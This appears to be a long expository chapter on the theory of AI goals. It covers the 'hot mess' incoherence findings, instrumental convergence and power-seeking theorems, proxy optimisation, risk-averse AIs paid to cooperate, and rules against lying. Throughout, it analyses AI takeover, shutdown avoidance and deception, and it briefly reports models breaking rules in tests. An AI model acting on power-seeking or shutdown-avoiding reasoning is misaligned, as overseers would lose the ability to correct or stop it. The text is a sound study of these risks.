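A model can fail at a task because it consistently pursued the wrong goal or because it pursued no goal consistently. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) noted that fears about a superintelligent paperclip-maker assume the first kind of failure, although people, the most intelligent creatures we know of, are often a "hot mess" of changing and conflicting objectives.

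Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this into a measurement by dividing a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always says 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. Another model says 7 half the time and 13 the other half, so it is right on average but has a variance of 9. Both have a mean squared error of 9. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1.

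Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. When the researchers split the attempts at the same question into shorter and longer ones, the two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer ones were less consistent. The pattern therefore wasn't only due to hard questions taking longer.

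Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions tended to be less consistent. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go faster than they learned to get there reliably.

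Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics on online forums quickly objected. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that error-incoherence measures only the share of error that comes from variance. A model with tiny errors, nearly all of them from variance, would therefore count as extremely incoherent, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that longer chains of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible, so the scatter might come from the questions rather than the models.

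The tasks are a more serious limitation, because they don't cover the case people worry about most, where the training objective is wrong. Hägele and colleagues believe the objective was essentially right for all of the tasks. Where it is wrong, they expect consistent errors to dominate, because better models would pursue the wrong objective more reliably.

Inconsistent results also don't imply an inconsistent aim. A chess player who always wants to win can lose in many different ways, and this measure would count her losses as incoherent. Conversely, a model that gives the same wrong answer to a physics question every time probably has a misconception, not a goal. The finding is therefore compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' evidence that larger models make more coherent choices, since a model can rank outcomes consistently without reliably achieving the ones it ranks highest.

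Checking whether different failures lead to the same outcome is a more useful way to find evidence of a wrong aim. GPT-5 mini's failures did, since its rule-breaking nearly always favoured security or privacy, no matter which rule it had to follow.

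## What most terminal goals have in common

We may have to predict what an AI system will do without knowing its terminal goal. A factory system that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to make staples both need electricity and steel, and neither can make anything if someone switches it off. If almost every terminal goal gives an agent reason to pursue the same few instrumental goals, we can expect the agent to pursue those, whatever else it wants.

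### Orthogonality and convergence

Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, which he calls the *orthogonality thesis*. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. If he is right, we can't assume that a very intelligent system will value knowledge and kindness, as wise people tend to. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays and would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit calls this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning.

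Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely or that designers can easily give a system the goal they want.

Bostrom's second thesis is *instrumental convergence*. Across a wide range of final goals and situations, some things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Later writers have grouped most of these together as *power*. Omohundro had called such goals "drives", which Bostrom finds misleading because people can share a goal without having a drive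 towards it. For example, people with all sorts of aims file tax returns to avoid trouble.

Bostrom adds several qualifications. An agent with good advisers may need little intelligence of its own, and acquiring resources may not be worthwhile, or may be impossible because rivals already hold them. He thinks the case for unlimited acquisition is strongest for a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Once it could build a self-copying space probe, launching one would give it the resources of a large part of the universe.

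### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into a theorem about Markov decision processes. In a simplified version of their main example, a robot can shut down for good, or it can stay on and settle in the kitchen, the library or the workshop. It maximises its long-run average reward, so only the state it ends up in matters.

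Suppose the rewards for the four final states are 1, 2, 3 and 4, in some order. There are 24 possible orders. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, one of the rooms has the highest reward, so the robot should stay on.

"Most reward functions" favour survival in this sense. Turner and colleagues take any collection of numbers, assign them to the states in every possible way, and count how many assignments favour staying on and how many favour shutdown. For some collections, many assignments favour neither. If the numbers are 1, 1, 1 and 0, the robot has a reason to stay on only when shutdown gets the 0, and otherwise it doesn't matter what the robot does. But no collection has more assignments that favour shutdown than assignments that favour staying on. Whenever shutdown has the highest reward, we can swap its reward with the kitchen's to get an assignment that favours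 staying on. Each assignment that favours shutdown is therefore matched by one that favours staying on, and swapping with the other two rooms gives still more that favour staying on.

With 999 rooms and no two rewards equal, shutdown would be the best choice in only one of every thousand ways of assigning the rewards. The same argument works whenever the long-run possibilities after one choice include a relabelled copy of those after another. In the video game *Pac-Man*, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, though hardly any of them resemble the game's actual score.

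Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (V(s) − R(s)) over the possible reward functions.

V(s) is the value of the state under the best policy, R(s) is its reward, and γ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is, and the fraction converts the total into an amount per step. If each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others, shutdown has a power of 1/2. A robot that can still choose among the three rooms has a power of 3/4, because that is the average value of the highest of three such rewards.

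Seeking power in this sense isn't always the best policy. In another of their examples, going north gives an agent more power than going north-east, but going north is the best move for only a third of random reward functions. For the others, it is a detour.

The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally, that it can see everything relevant and that there are finitely many states. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would also gather resources at the expense of others. They accept that the share of reward functions that favor power-seeking is not the probability that an agent's actual reward will favor it, because designers try to specify good rewards rather than choosing them at random. But they argue that it may still be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

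### Drawing a goal at random

Tarsney proves related results without assuming that the agent adds up rewards. His agent moves through a decision tree, where some forks are choices and others are chance events, until it reaches one of finitely many outcomes. Each plan gives every outcome some probability, so choosing a plan means choosing a lottery over outcomes. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries.

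The agent maximises expected utility, but we don't know its utility function. Tarsney represents our ignorance by drawing the function at random, under three conditions:

- *Symmetry*: swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely function.
- *Regularity*: every range of utility functions has some chance of coming up.
- *Non-uniformity*: the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero.

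He then defines three strengths of convergence. Suppose an agent must choose between two paths, one of which gives it more power. Power is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to take that path as the other, *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to take it, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent takes it with probability 1. In each case, the claim must hold for every way of drawing the utility function that meets the three conditions.

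Suppose one road leads to a shop with apples and bread, and another leads to a shop with apples, bread and cheese. The agent can have one item, and the roads are otherwise alike. If cheese is its favourite, it takes the second road. Otherwise it is indifferent and tosses a coin. If each item is equally likely to be its favourite, and leaving aside ties, it takes the second road with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

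Tarsney's Proposition 1 generalises this. If one path offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to take it, so power in this sense is strictly convergent. The larger set can't be worse, because it contains the best lottery of the smaller one. Tarsney shows that it is sometimes better by using the fact that an agent can toss coins to mix its options, so the smaller set already contains every mixture of its lotteries. For any lottery outside such a set, some utility function ranks it above everything inside, as do all sufficiently similar functions. By regularity, there is some chance of drawing one of them.

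Proposition 2 gives absolute convergence but requires stronger assumptions. Suppose one vending machine gives out an apple, bread or cheese, each with probability 1/3. A second machine lets you choose an item, then gives you that item with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/4. Anyone who prefers some items to others will do better on average with the second machine.

The first machine's lottery lies in the interior of the second machine's set, so we can change its probabilities slightly in any direction and still have a lottery that the second machine offers. In Tarsney's proof, we take the best lottery on the less powerful path and move a little probability from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more. The agent prefers the resulting lottery, which is still available on the more powerful path. This works for every agent that prefers some outcomes to others.

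An agent will therefore give up something for this kind of power. Suppose an agent cares only about cheese, and the second machine sometimes breaks down and gives out an apple whatever the agent chooses. If it breaks down with probability p, the agent's chance of cheese is (1 − p)/2, which is better than 1/3 as long as p is below 1/3.

Tarsney thinks these results partly vindicate Bostrom's list. A dead agent has only one lottery left, and it could have got roughly the same one by surviving and doing nothing. An agent that receives free information can ignore it, so it loses no options. Money and energy may extend an agent's options in every direction, though Tarsney calls this connection more tenuous.

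### Why power doesn't always predict the choice

The two propositions rarely apply exactly, because most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney therefore tries comparing only the sizes of the sets of outcomes an agent can bring about, ignoring which outcomes they contain. Under this definition, one path gives more power than another if, after we relabel the outcomes, it offers everything the other does and something extra.

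But the extra options may not make a random agent more likely to choose the set that contains them. For example, one machine might give apples, bread and cheese with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while another has two buttons, one giving them with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping apples and bread turns the first machine's lottery into the second machine's first button, so the second machine gives more power. But agents who prefer apples to bread will use the first machine, and those who prefer bread will use the second. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so convergence here is only weak. Tarsney recovers strict convergence by requiring the relabelled set to lie in the interior of the larger one.

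His Proposition 5 shows that no definition of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what a random agent will do. Suppose there are four outcomes. On one path, the agent can remove one outcome, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. On the other, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6. The table shows the agent's expected utility if it assigns a utility of 1 to the outcomes it finds good and 0 to the rest. The last column adds a third path, on which the agent can give any outcome a probability of 99%, with the remaining 1% divided equally among the others.

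| Outcomes the agent finds good | Remove one outcome | Raise one to 1/2 | Choose one with 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All but one | 1 | 5/6 | 0.997 |
| Two | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.993 |
| Only one | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.99 |

An agent that is content with all but one outcome mainly needs to avoid the bad one. It prefers removal, which gives it an acceptable outcome with probability 1, compared with 5/6 on the second path. An agent that is content with only one outcome needs to make that one likely, so it prefers the second path, where the probability is 1/2 rather than 1/3. In general, with four outcomes, an agent prefers removal exactly when the combined value of its two middle outcomes is greater than that of its best and worst.

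We can't use symmetry to work out which kind of agent to expect, because it only lets us swap utilities between outcomes, not change how many of them are high. A random agent will probably choose removal if almost all the agents we might draw are easy to please, and the second path if almost all are hard to please. Both ways of drawing agents can meet all three of Tarsney's conditions, so we need to know something about the agent's goal to predict its choice.

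Near-absolute power largely restores the prediction. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, which is the best possible position whatever its utility function. An agent with nearly absolute power can do almost as well, so hard-to-please agents would give up a great deal to get that power. In the table, the 99% path is far better than either alternative for an agent that wants one outcome. The easy-to-please agent still prefers removal, but by only a third of a percentage point.

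Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts the most about AI systems that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, unless they can already expect to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to seek it. It would predict much less in a world like ours, where nobody comes close to absolute power and people who seek power give up other things, such as a quiet life.

### From usefulness to pursuit

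An agent won't necessarily seek power just because power would help it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate when discussing AI risk.

1. *Goal realization*: some things would improve the chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
2. *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
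3. *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The first claim is the easiest to defend, though it isn't trivial. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that it needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, notes that having more options can be a burden, because choosing among them takes effort and other people may resent the agent for having them.

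Even if something would help an agent achieve its goals, the agent won't necessarily try to get it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Gallow could use a billion dollars but isn't likely to try to get it, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

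The best reply is that Tarsney's propositions concern what agents choose, not only what would be useful to them. The utility function includes everything the agent cares about, so if it cares about not robbing banks, it assigns a low utility to outcomes in which it has robbed one. An agent might also dislike seeking power in itself. Tarsney says that if we know nothing about the agent, it is no more likely to dislike this than to like it, so on balance it may still lean towards power. That seems right given such ignorance, but we usually know something about a real system, because developers usually try to train systems not to seize power. We may not know how well the training worked.

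Going from the second claim to the third requires much more. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, which is a way of pursuing power, but he doesn't want to rule the world and thinks few people do. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy all their competitors, since they may care at least a little about their competitors' people.

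The reply is that an AI system might have a much better chance of gaining near-absolute power than any person or country has had, and that an agent whose goals are hard to satisfy would take large risks to get it. Tarsney adds that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent AI seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry. But he doesn't claim to have shown that the chance is anywhere near that high when seeking power has large downsides.

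Even an agent that seeks great power needn't take it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes scarce when people want different things and won't give way. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) suggests that an AI system that could one day operate away from Earth might do best to cooperate with people in the meantime. That would reduce the conflict over resources, but the system might still do better by cooperating only until it could leave.

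### Misaligned in what way?

A common argument for the third claim starts from the difficulty of giving AI systems the right goals. Thorstad replies that slightly wrong goals aren't enough. A system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but would have no reason to take over the world. It would have a reason only if its goals were wrong in a particular way, for example if it cared far too little about people losing control of their future, or wanted something enough to sacrifice that control for it.

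He doubts that mistakes in training will go that far, since the usual examples come from simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. It also rejected the idea of collecting keys without opening any chests.

These answers show that the model understood what was wrong with the plans, which Langosco and colleagues' maze agent could not do. But a model can understand a mistake and still make it. Arghal and colleagues' language model sometimes fetched a key when there was no door to open, and the studies of models' preferences found that what a model says it prefers is a poor guide to what it will work for. Thorstad's point about degree still holds, because fetching a useless key is very far from a catastrophe.

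### What the theorem leaves out

Thorstad also objects more directly that the theorem of Turner and colleagues is mostly about avoiding shutdown. The theorem would help explain why people couldn't stop a system that was already trying to take over, but it doesn't show that a system would try. The natural response is that people's ability to switch a system off is a kind of power over it, so a system that prevents this has already taken some power from them, though this is still far from taking all of it.

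Another objection is that the result depends on how we count states. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, in which it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If the robot with three rooms could count sheep in ten different ways, Dreamland would contain the highest reward in 10/13 of the possible orderings, compared with only 1/4 for shutdown. By the theorem's reasoning, most reward functions would now favour entering Dreamland. If that is right, we can solve the problem by telling AI systems about Dreamland. But a sensible agent might see no real difference between ways of counting sheep, in which case we can't draw conclusions about survival by counting states either.

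The best answer is to count only differences that a goal might plausibly be about. The outside world has far more of these than there are among ten ways of counting sheep. But this assumes something about which goals are likely, which the theorem was meant to avoid. Tarsney's symmetry condition has the same weakness, because it treats all outcomes alike, however we divide them up.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that shuffling an agent's rewards tells us little about the agent. Suppose someone values helping an old woman across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that the first person could easily have turned out that way. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most ways of shuffling the four numbers favour a crime, but the person is no more likely to commit one.

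One reply is that training doesn't fully determine an agent's goal. The maze agent that collected keys had training consistent with either keys or chests as the goal, and nobody chose which it would learn. Later theorems are meant to account for learning. According to *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy*, they extend the result to wider classes of decision-makers and show that, under simplifying assumptions, power-seeking can remain likely in trained agents even if their policies aren't optimal.

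The objection still seems to me the strongest of the three.

The probability that training produces each goal is what matters, and we can't learn it by counting permutations. But not knowing this probability doesn't show that real systems will have harmless goals either.

### Random desires without a taste for power

Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that the desires of a superintelligent agent he calls Sia are random, and asks what she would probably do. Her desires assign a number to every way the world could be. The numbers are independent of each other and have the same expected value, and each is as likely to be above that value by any given amount as below it by the same amount.

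If Sia faces a single decision between two options, such as seizing a power station or leaving it alone, she is equally likely to prefer either. This is because for any set of desires that favours seizing it, there is an equally likely set that replaces each like with an equally strong dislike, and so favours leaving it alone.

Gallow does find some biases when Sia has more options or faces a series of decisions. She is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. An option with many possible results tends to have a value close to the average, because the good and bad results cancel out, whereas an option with one certain result is more often the best (and more often the worst). Gallow doubts that this favours the goals on Bostrom's list, since nobody can be sure what a new technology or an improved mind will lead to. He also finds that Sia often tends to preserve her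 desires.

The bias closest to power-seeking is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can have only one of five prizes, and must either take the one offered today or wait and choose from the other four. She takes today's only if she likes it best, so she waits with probability 4/5. But this bias can work against survival. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can choose safety, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Other things being equal, she is more likely to play than to choose safety straight away, because more possible plans begin with playing.

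Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis is mostly false but true in a few respects. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than this suggests, and much of the difference comes from what they count as an outcome. In Tarsney's model, two paths can lead to the same outcome. Gallow allows Sia to care about the path too, so apples from the first shop and apples from the second are different outcomes. The second shop then no longer offers everything the first one does, so Proposition 1 doesn't apply. If Sia's desires for all five outcomes are random, she takes the road to the larger shop with a probability of 3/5, compared with 2/3 before. She still leans towards having more options, but she isn't guaranteed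 to choose them.

Gallow's version is more realistic for an agent we know nothing about, since such an agent might care how it gets what it wants. We can't use either version to work out what trained systems want, and Gallow thinks we need experiments for that.

### Managing instrumental goals

Once an AI system has a long and difficult task, some instrumental goals may come with it. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains this with Aristotle's idea of *hypothetical necessity*, which means that something is necessary for achieving a certain end. Bricks don't by nature have to become a house, but anyone who wants a brick house needs bricks. In the same way, a system with a long task and limited resources may have to acquire more resources, even though no designer gave it that goal.

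Other behaviour of this kind may arise by accident. Aristotle's example is a man who goes to the market to buy vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Similarly, a user's request might combine with a system's abilities in a way nobody planned.

Fourie concludes that we should treat instrumental goals as features of complex AI systems and manage them, rather than try to eliminate them like software bugs. This is persuasive in general, because a system that pursued no means could hardly achieve anything. But which means are necessary depends on the end, the environment and the time available, so designers may be able to remove a particular instrumental goal by changing one of these. Fourie suggests shortening the period over which systems plan, which would give them less reason to acquire resources or preserve themselves. If Sia's only goal were to bring you a quart of milk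 from the shop as soon as possible, as in Gallow's example, stopping to acquire resources would only make you wait longer.

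## How the content of a terminal goal shapes its long-run effects

Many goals, unlike fetching milk, give an agent strong reasons to acquire resources. We can see why by changing one feature of a goal at a time: what it leaves out, whether it can be satisfied, how far into the future it extends, and whether it covers the agent's conduct as well as results.

### What it leaves out

Suppose people have 12 units of resources to divide among food, housing, health and friendship. Their utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of the four amounts, so an extra unit of something matters less the more of it they already have, and having none is infinitely bad. The best division is 3 units of each.

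They give the job to an agent whose terminal goal includes only food and housing. The table shows what happens as the agent pursues this goal further.

| Food and housing, each | Health and friendship, each | Agent's utility | People's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (start) | 4 | 1.39 | 4.16 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.20 | 4.39 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| 5.9 | 0.1 | 3.55 | −1.06 |
| 6 | 0 | 3.58 | Minus infinity |

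At first the agent makes people better off. If it stopped at 5 units each, they would be worse off than at the start, but not disastrously. The last unit is disastrous for them and hardly adds to the agent's utility. The agent cuts health and friendship because they use up resources, not because it is opposed to them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove two general theorems about such cases. In their model, people value a number of attributes of the world, and the agent's goal counts only some of them. The agent's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute it counts. The possible states are limited, and having more of any attribute uses up some of that limit. The first theorem says that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every uncounted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Suppose the goal counts food but not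 friendship. If any friendship were left, the agent could give up a little of it for more food and score higher, so it wouldn't have finished optimising.

The second theorem is about how bad this is for people, whose utility is continuous and rises with all the attributes. It requires that, for every level of utility *u*, the states that the resource limit allows and that give people at least *u* form a *compact* set, which means that the set includes its boundary and doesn't go on forever in any direction. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete goal eventually pushes people's utility below any level we name, provided that some uncounted attribute can fall low enough. If the condition fails, this guarantee fails for at least one incomplete goal. The 12-unit example meets the condition once we measure each thing by the logarithm of its amount.

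Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the proviso matters a great deal. In his example, people start with 2 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, and their utility is the total. An agent that maximises happiness alone leaves them with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so their utility rises from 4 to about 4.25. Similarly, if something kept health and friendship from falling below 2 units each, our agent would stop at the third row of the table, and people would be no worse off than at the start. Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a lowest value, although an incomplete goal can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

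He proposes a simpler condition, *Actual Balance*, which says that some uncounted attribute is above its minimum now, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. For example, hardly anyone would give up all their health for any amount of food and housing. Together with the first theorem, this condition implies that full optimisation leaves people worse off than if the agent had done nothing. It seems a better basis for the worry because it only requires us to rank states.

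Both theorems assume that the agent can always trade one attribute for another, but often it can't. Hungry people fall ill, so an agent that cares only about food may improve health as well. A more capable agent has more ways to provide food without improving health.

Capability is also central to Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. A robot that moves at random will fall over and lie there, they point out, whereas a superintelligent robot with a random goal would rearrange the world. They prove that a goal is safe for an agent that pursues it perfectly only if it contains at least

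D / p

bits of information about what people want. Here p is the agent's average chance of being able to bring about a given outcome, for whichever outcome is easiest. D depends on how much better the result has to be than what an arbitrary goal would achieve. For example, if the best possible result is 1, an arbitrary goal achieves about 0.01 and we insist on 0.5, then D is about 2.3. If p is one in a million, the goal needs at least 2.3 million bits.

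The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping similar outcomes would hardly help, but they assume that an agent that can bring about one outcome in a group can bring about all of them. This is doubtful for broad groups, because an agent may easily produce some future in which the lights stay on but be unable to produce a specific one.

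They also prove that a goal containing very little information can still do some good if we limit how hard the agent optimises, and they call this result "Goldilocks' Law". In the table, the ideal agent would stop at 3 units each.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other remedies. If the agent has to leave unchanged everything its goal doesn't count, any gain by its own measure is a gain for people. If people can also keep changing the goal, so that the agent always gives up some of what they need least for more of what they need most, it eventually reaches the best possible state. But someone has to know what people need most and least, and the agent may resist having its goal changed. Neth prefers stopping the agent when things start to get worse. That takes much less measurement, though people may notice the decline too late.

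### Whether anything can satisfy it

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of seizing all the world's resources and will get nothing if it fails. People offer it a guaranteed 1% of those resources if it cooperates.

| How the agent values resources | Utility of the gamble | Utility of the offer |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its share | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Fully satisfied by a 1% share | 0.5 | 1 |

The first agent gambles and the second accepts the offer. Without the offer, the second would gamble too, because 0.5 is better than nothing. A satisfiable goal makes an agent safer only if the agent can satisfy it without taking over.

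Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report from a research organisation, proposes to make use of this. Developers would train AI systems so that money and computing power have sharply diminishing value for them, whatever their terminal goals are, and would then pay them to cooperate. One of the report's examples is the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the system's wealth in dollars. Owning the universe has a utility of about 1. Suppose the system thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of success, and that there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. It cooperates if

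0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which means that x has to be more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393. If it were 90% sure of being paid, $82 would be enough. A system that valued resources in proportion to their amount would want more than half the universe, even if it trusted people completely.

If the system thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to pay, no sum is enough. Forethought accepts this for extremely powerful systems and hopes to make deals with weaker ones that come earlier. Developers could also make a system too easy to satisfy. If we replace 0.01 with 1 in the formula, the system would rather try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than have a 51% chance of receiving $394, because $10 is almost all it wants.

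Another objection is that an agent can never be sure it has satisfied its goal. Suppose a system wants 100 paperclips and no more. It has made them, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it miscounted. If each recount cuts the chance of a mistake to a tenth of what it was, the first adds 0.009 to the system's expected utility, the second 0.0009, and so on. If the system wants nothing else, it will go on counting forever, and might acquire better counting machines and guards for the paperclips.

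One reply is to penalise the agent for effort. If each recount reduces its reward by 0.001, the system counts once more and stops. But how much checking an agent will do despite the penalty depends on its attitude to risk. *TAP* (2026) gives an example in which acting at once has a 10% chance of losing 1.5, an average loss of 0.15, while checking first loses 0.3 and removes the risk. An agent that maximises its average reward acts at once. A risk-averse agent with the example's settings would give up as much as 0.53 to remove the risk, so it checks first. Risk aversion therefore makes an agent more inclined to check, even though it also makes takeover less attractive.

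A better reply is that drastic ways of making sure that the goal is met are risky. Suppose the agent is 99% sure of its paperclips and would lose them in a failed takeover. A takeover then makes sense only if it is more than 99% likely to succeed. So a weak agent will probably spend its extra effort on harmless things like recounting the paperclips, but the worry returns if the agent becomes so capable that taking over is the safest option.

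In an online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one critic suggested that risk-averse systems might wait until a takeover was more likely to succeed. The reply was that people could meanwhile pay them to reveal that they were misaligned, or to do safety research. Another critic thought risk aversion conflicts with having good terminal goals. For example, an AI system that wanted to help coordinate a slowdown in AI development would have to take some risks to get the resources for it. That seems right. Forethought recommends risk aversion for systems whose intended goal is something like following instructions, and treats maximising welfare as a different case.

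Without special training, newer models seem to be less risk-averse than older ones. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which counts as risk-neutral in this test. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious. The test doesn't distinguish between a model that dislikes risk and one that has little use for more tokens.

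Developers can change this attitude to some extent. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character with Forethought's utility function, who values a 50% chance of $100 at about $38. They trained four open models to behave as if they always had such a description in front of them. The models then made more risk-averse choices between numerical gambles, although the training had included no such choices. In Google's Gemma models, the risk aversion carried over strongly from money to computing time but only weakly to saving lives, and the largest Gemma model was too cautious in every gamble close to the break-even point.

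### How far into the future it reaches

A factory system can give up 10 paperclips now to have 100 more in thirty years. If it discounts the future by a factor of 0.999 a year, those 100 are worth 100 × 0.999³⁰ ≈ 97 to it now, so it accepts. With a factor of 0.9 they are worth about 4, so it refuses. The break-even factor is about 0.926.

A system that discounts the future will still choose a long plan if the return is large enough. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, it would give up 10 paperclips now for 236 in thirty years. A powerful system is more likely to find such an opportunity, so steep discounting restrains it much less than a weak one. Suppose the system can multiply its resources by g every year. Waiting n years multiplies the present value of what it can make by (0.9g)ⁿ, which keeps growing with n as long as g is more than about 1.11. A system that can double its resources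 every year will therefore keep investing, just as a patient one would, for as long as that growth lasts.

A system whose goal has a time cut-off, such as one that cares only about today's paperclips, ignores later costs as well as later returns, so it may run its machines until they break.

Turner and colleagues' theorem about keeping options open holds for every discount factor below 1, but their conjecture about gathering resources covers only factors close to 1, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes.

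Patience can also make an agent easier to restrain, because a patient agent has more to lose by forfeiting its future pay. Forethought's $394 is the present value of all the system's future pay. If the system discounts the future by 10% a year, that equals about 11 cents a day. At 0.1% a year, a tenth of a cent a day has the same present value.

It may be hard to adjust one of these features without changing another. When Dhoot and colleagues trained four models to be risk-averse, all four also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards over later ones.

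### Results and conduct

All the goals so far have been about results. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives *consequentialist* and contrast them with *deontological* ones, which judge the agent's actions directly. Training a system to imitate what people do is an example of a deontological objective. Marklund and colleagues see a clear drawback in judging only actions. Designers who don't know how to cure cancer can't tell a system which actions to take, but they can reward it for finding a cure.

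A goal can combine the two. Suppose the factory system will make 100,000 paperclips if it is honest with a supplier and 150,000 if it lies.

| Goal | Value of honesty | Value of lying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips only | 100,000 | 150,000 | Lie |
| Paperclips, minus 20,000 for each lie it tells | 100,000 | 130,000 | Lie |
| Paperclips, but never lie | 100,000 | Not allowed | Be honest |

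A rule against lying is also different from the goal of minimizing lies. If one lie would prevent five lies by other machines, a system with that goal would tell it, but a system following the rule would not.

Such a rule also weakens the case for expecting the agent to seek power, because Tarsney's strongest results don't hold for an agent that objects to certain ways of gaining it.

A capable system that is forbidden to lie will still look for the best plan that the rule allows. It might mislead a supplier with true statements, or get someone else to lie. A list of forbidden acts can be incomplete, just as a list of things people value can be.

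Rules are also hard to apply when an agent can't be sure whether an act will break them. Suppose the rule is never to tell the supplier anything false, and the system is deciding whether to say that payment will arrive on Friday, which has a 1% chance of being false. The system could handle this in at least three ways, and each has a problem.

- If a false statement is infinitely bad, so is a 1% chance of one, or a chance of one in a billion. The system could hardly say anything. It would also violate the continuity axiom, so no ordinary utility function would fit its preferences.
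- If a false statement counts as a loss of 1,000,000 paperclips, a 1% chance of one costs 10,000, and the system will make the promise if it gains more than that. But it will also tell a deliberate lie to gain more than 1,000,000.
- If the system may say anything that has less than a 1% chance of being false, it can make a hundred statements that each have a 0.9% chance. The chance that at least one is false is then about 60%, if they are independent. If we apply the limit to the whole plan instead, it can't make even two of them.

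The second way seems the most workable, but it protects less as the agent becomes able to gain more by breaking the rule.

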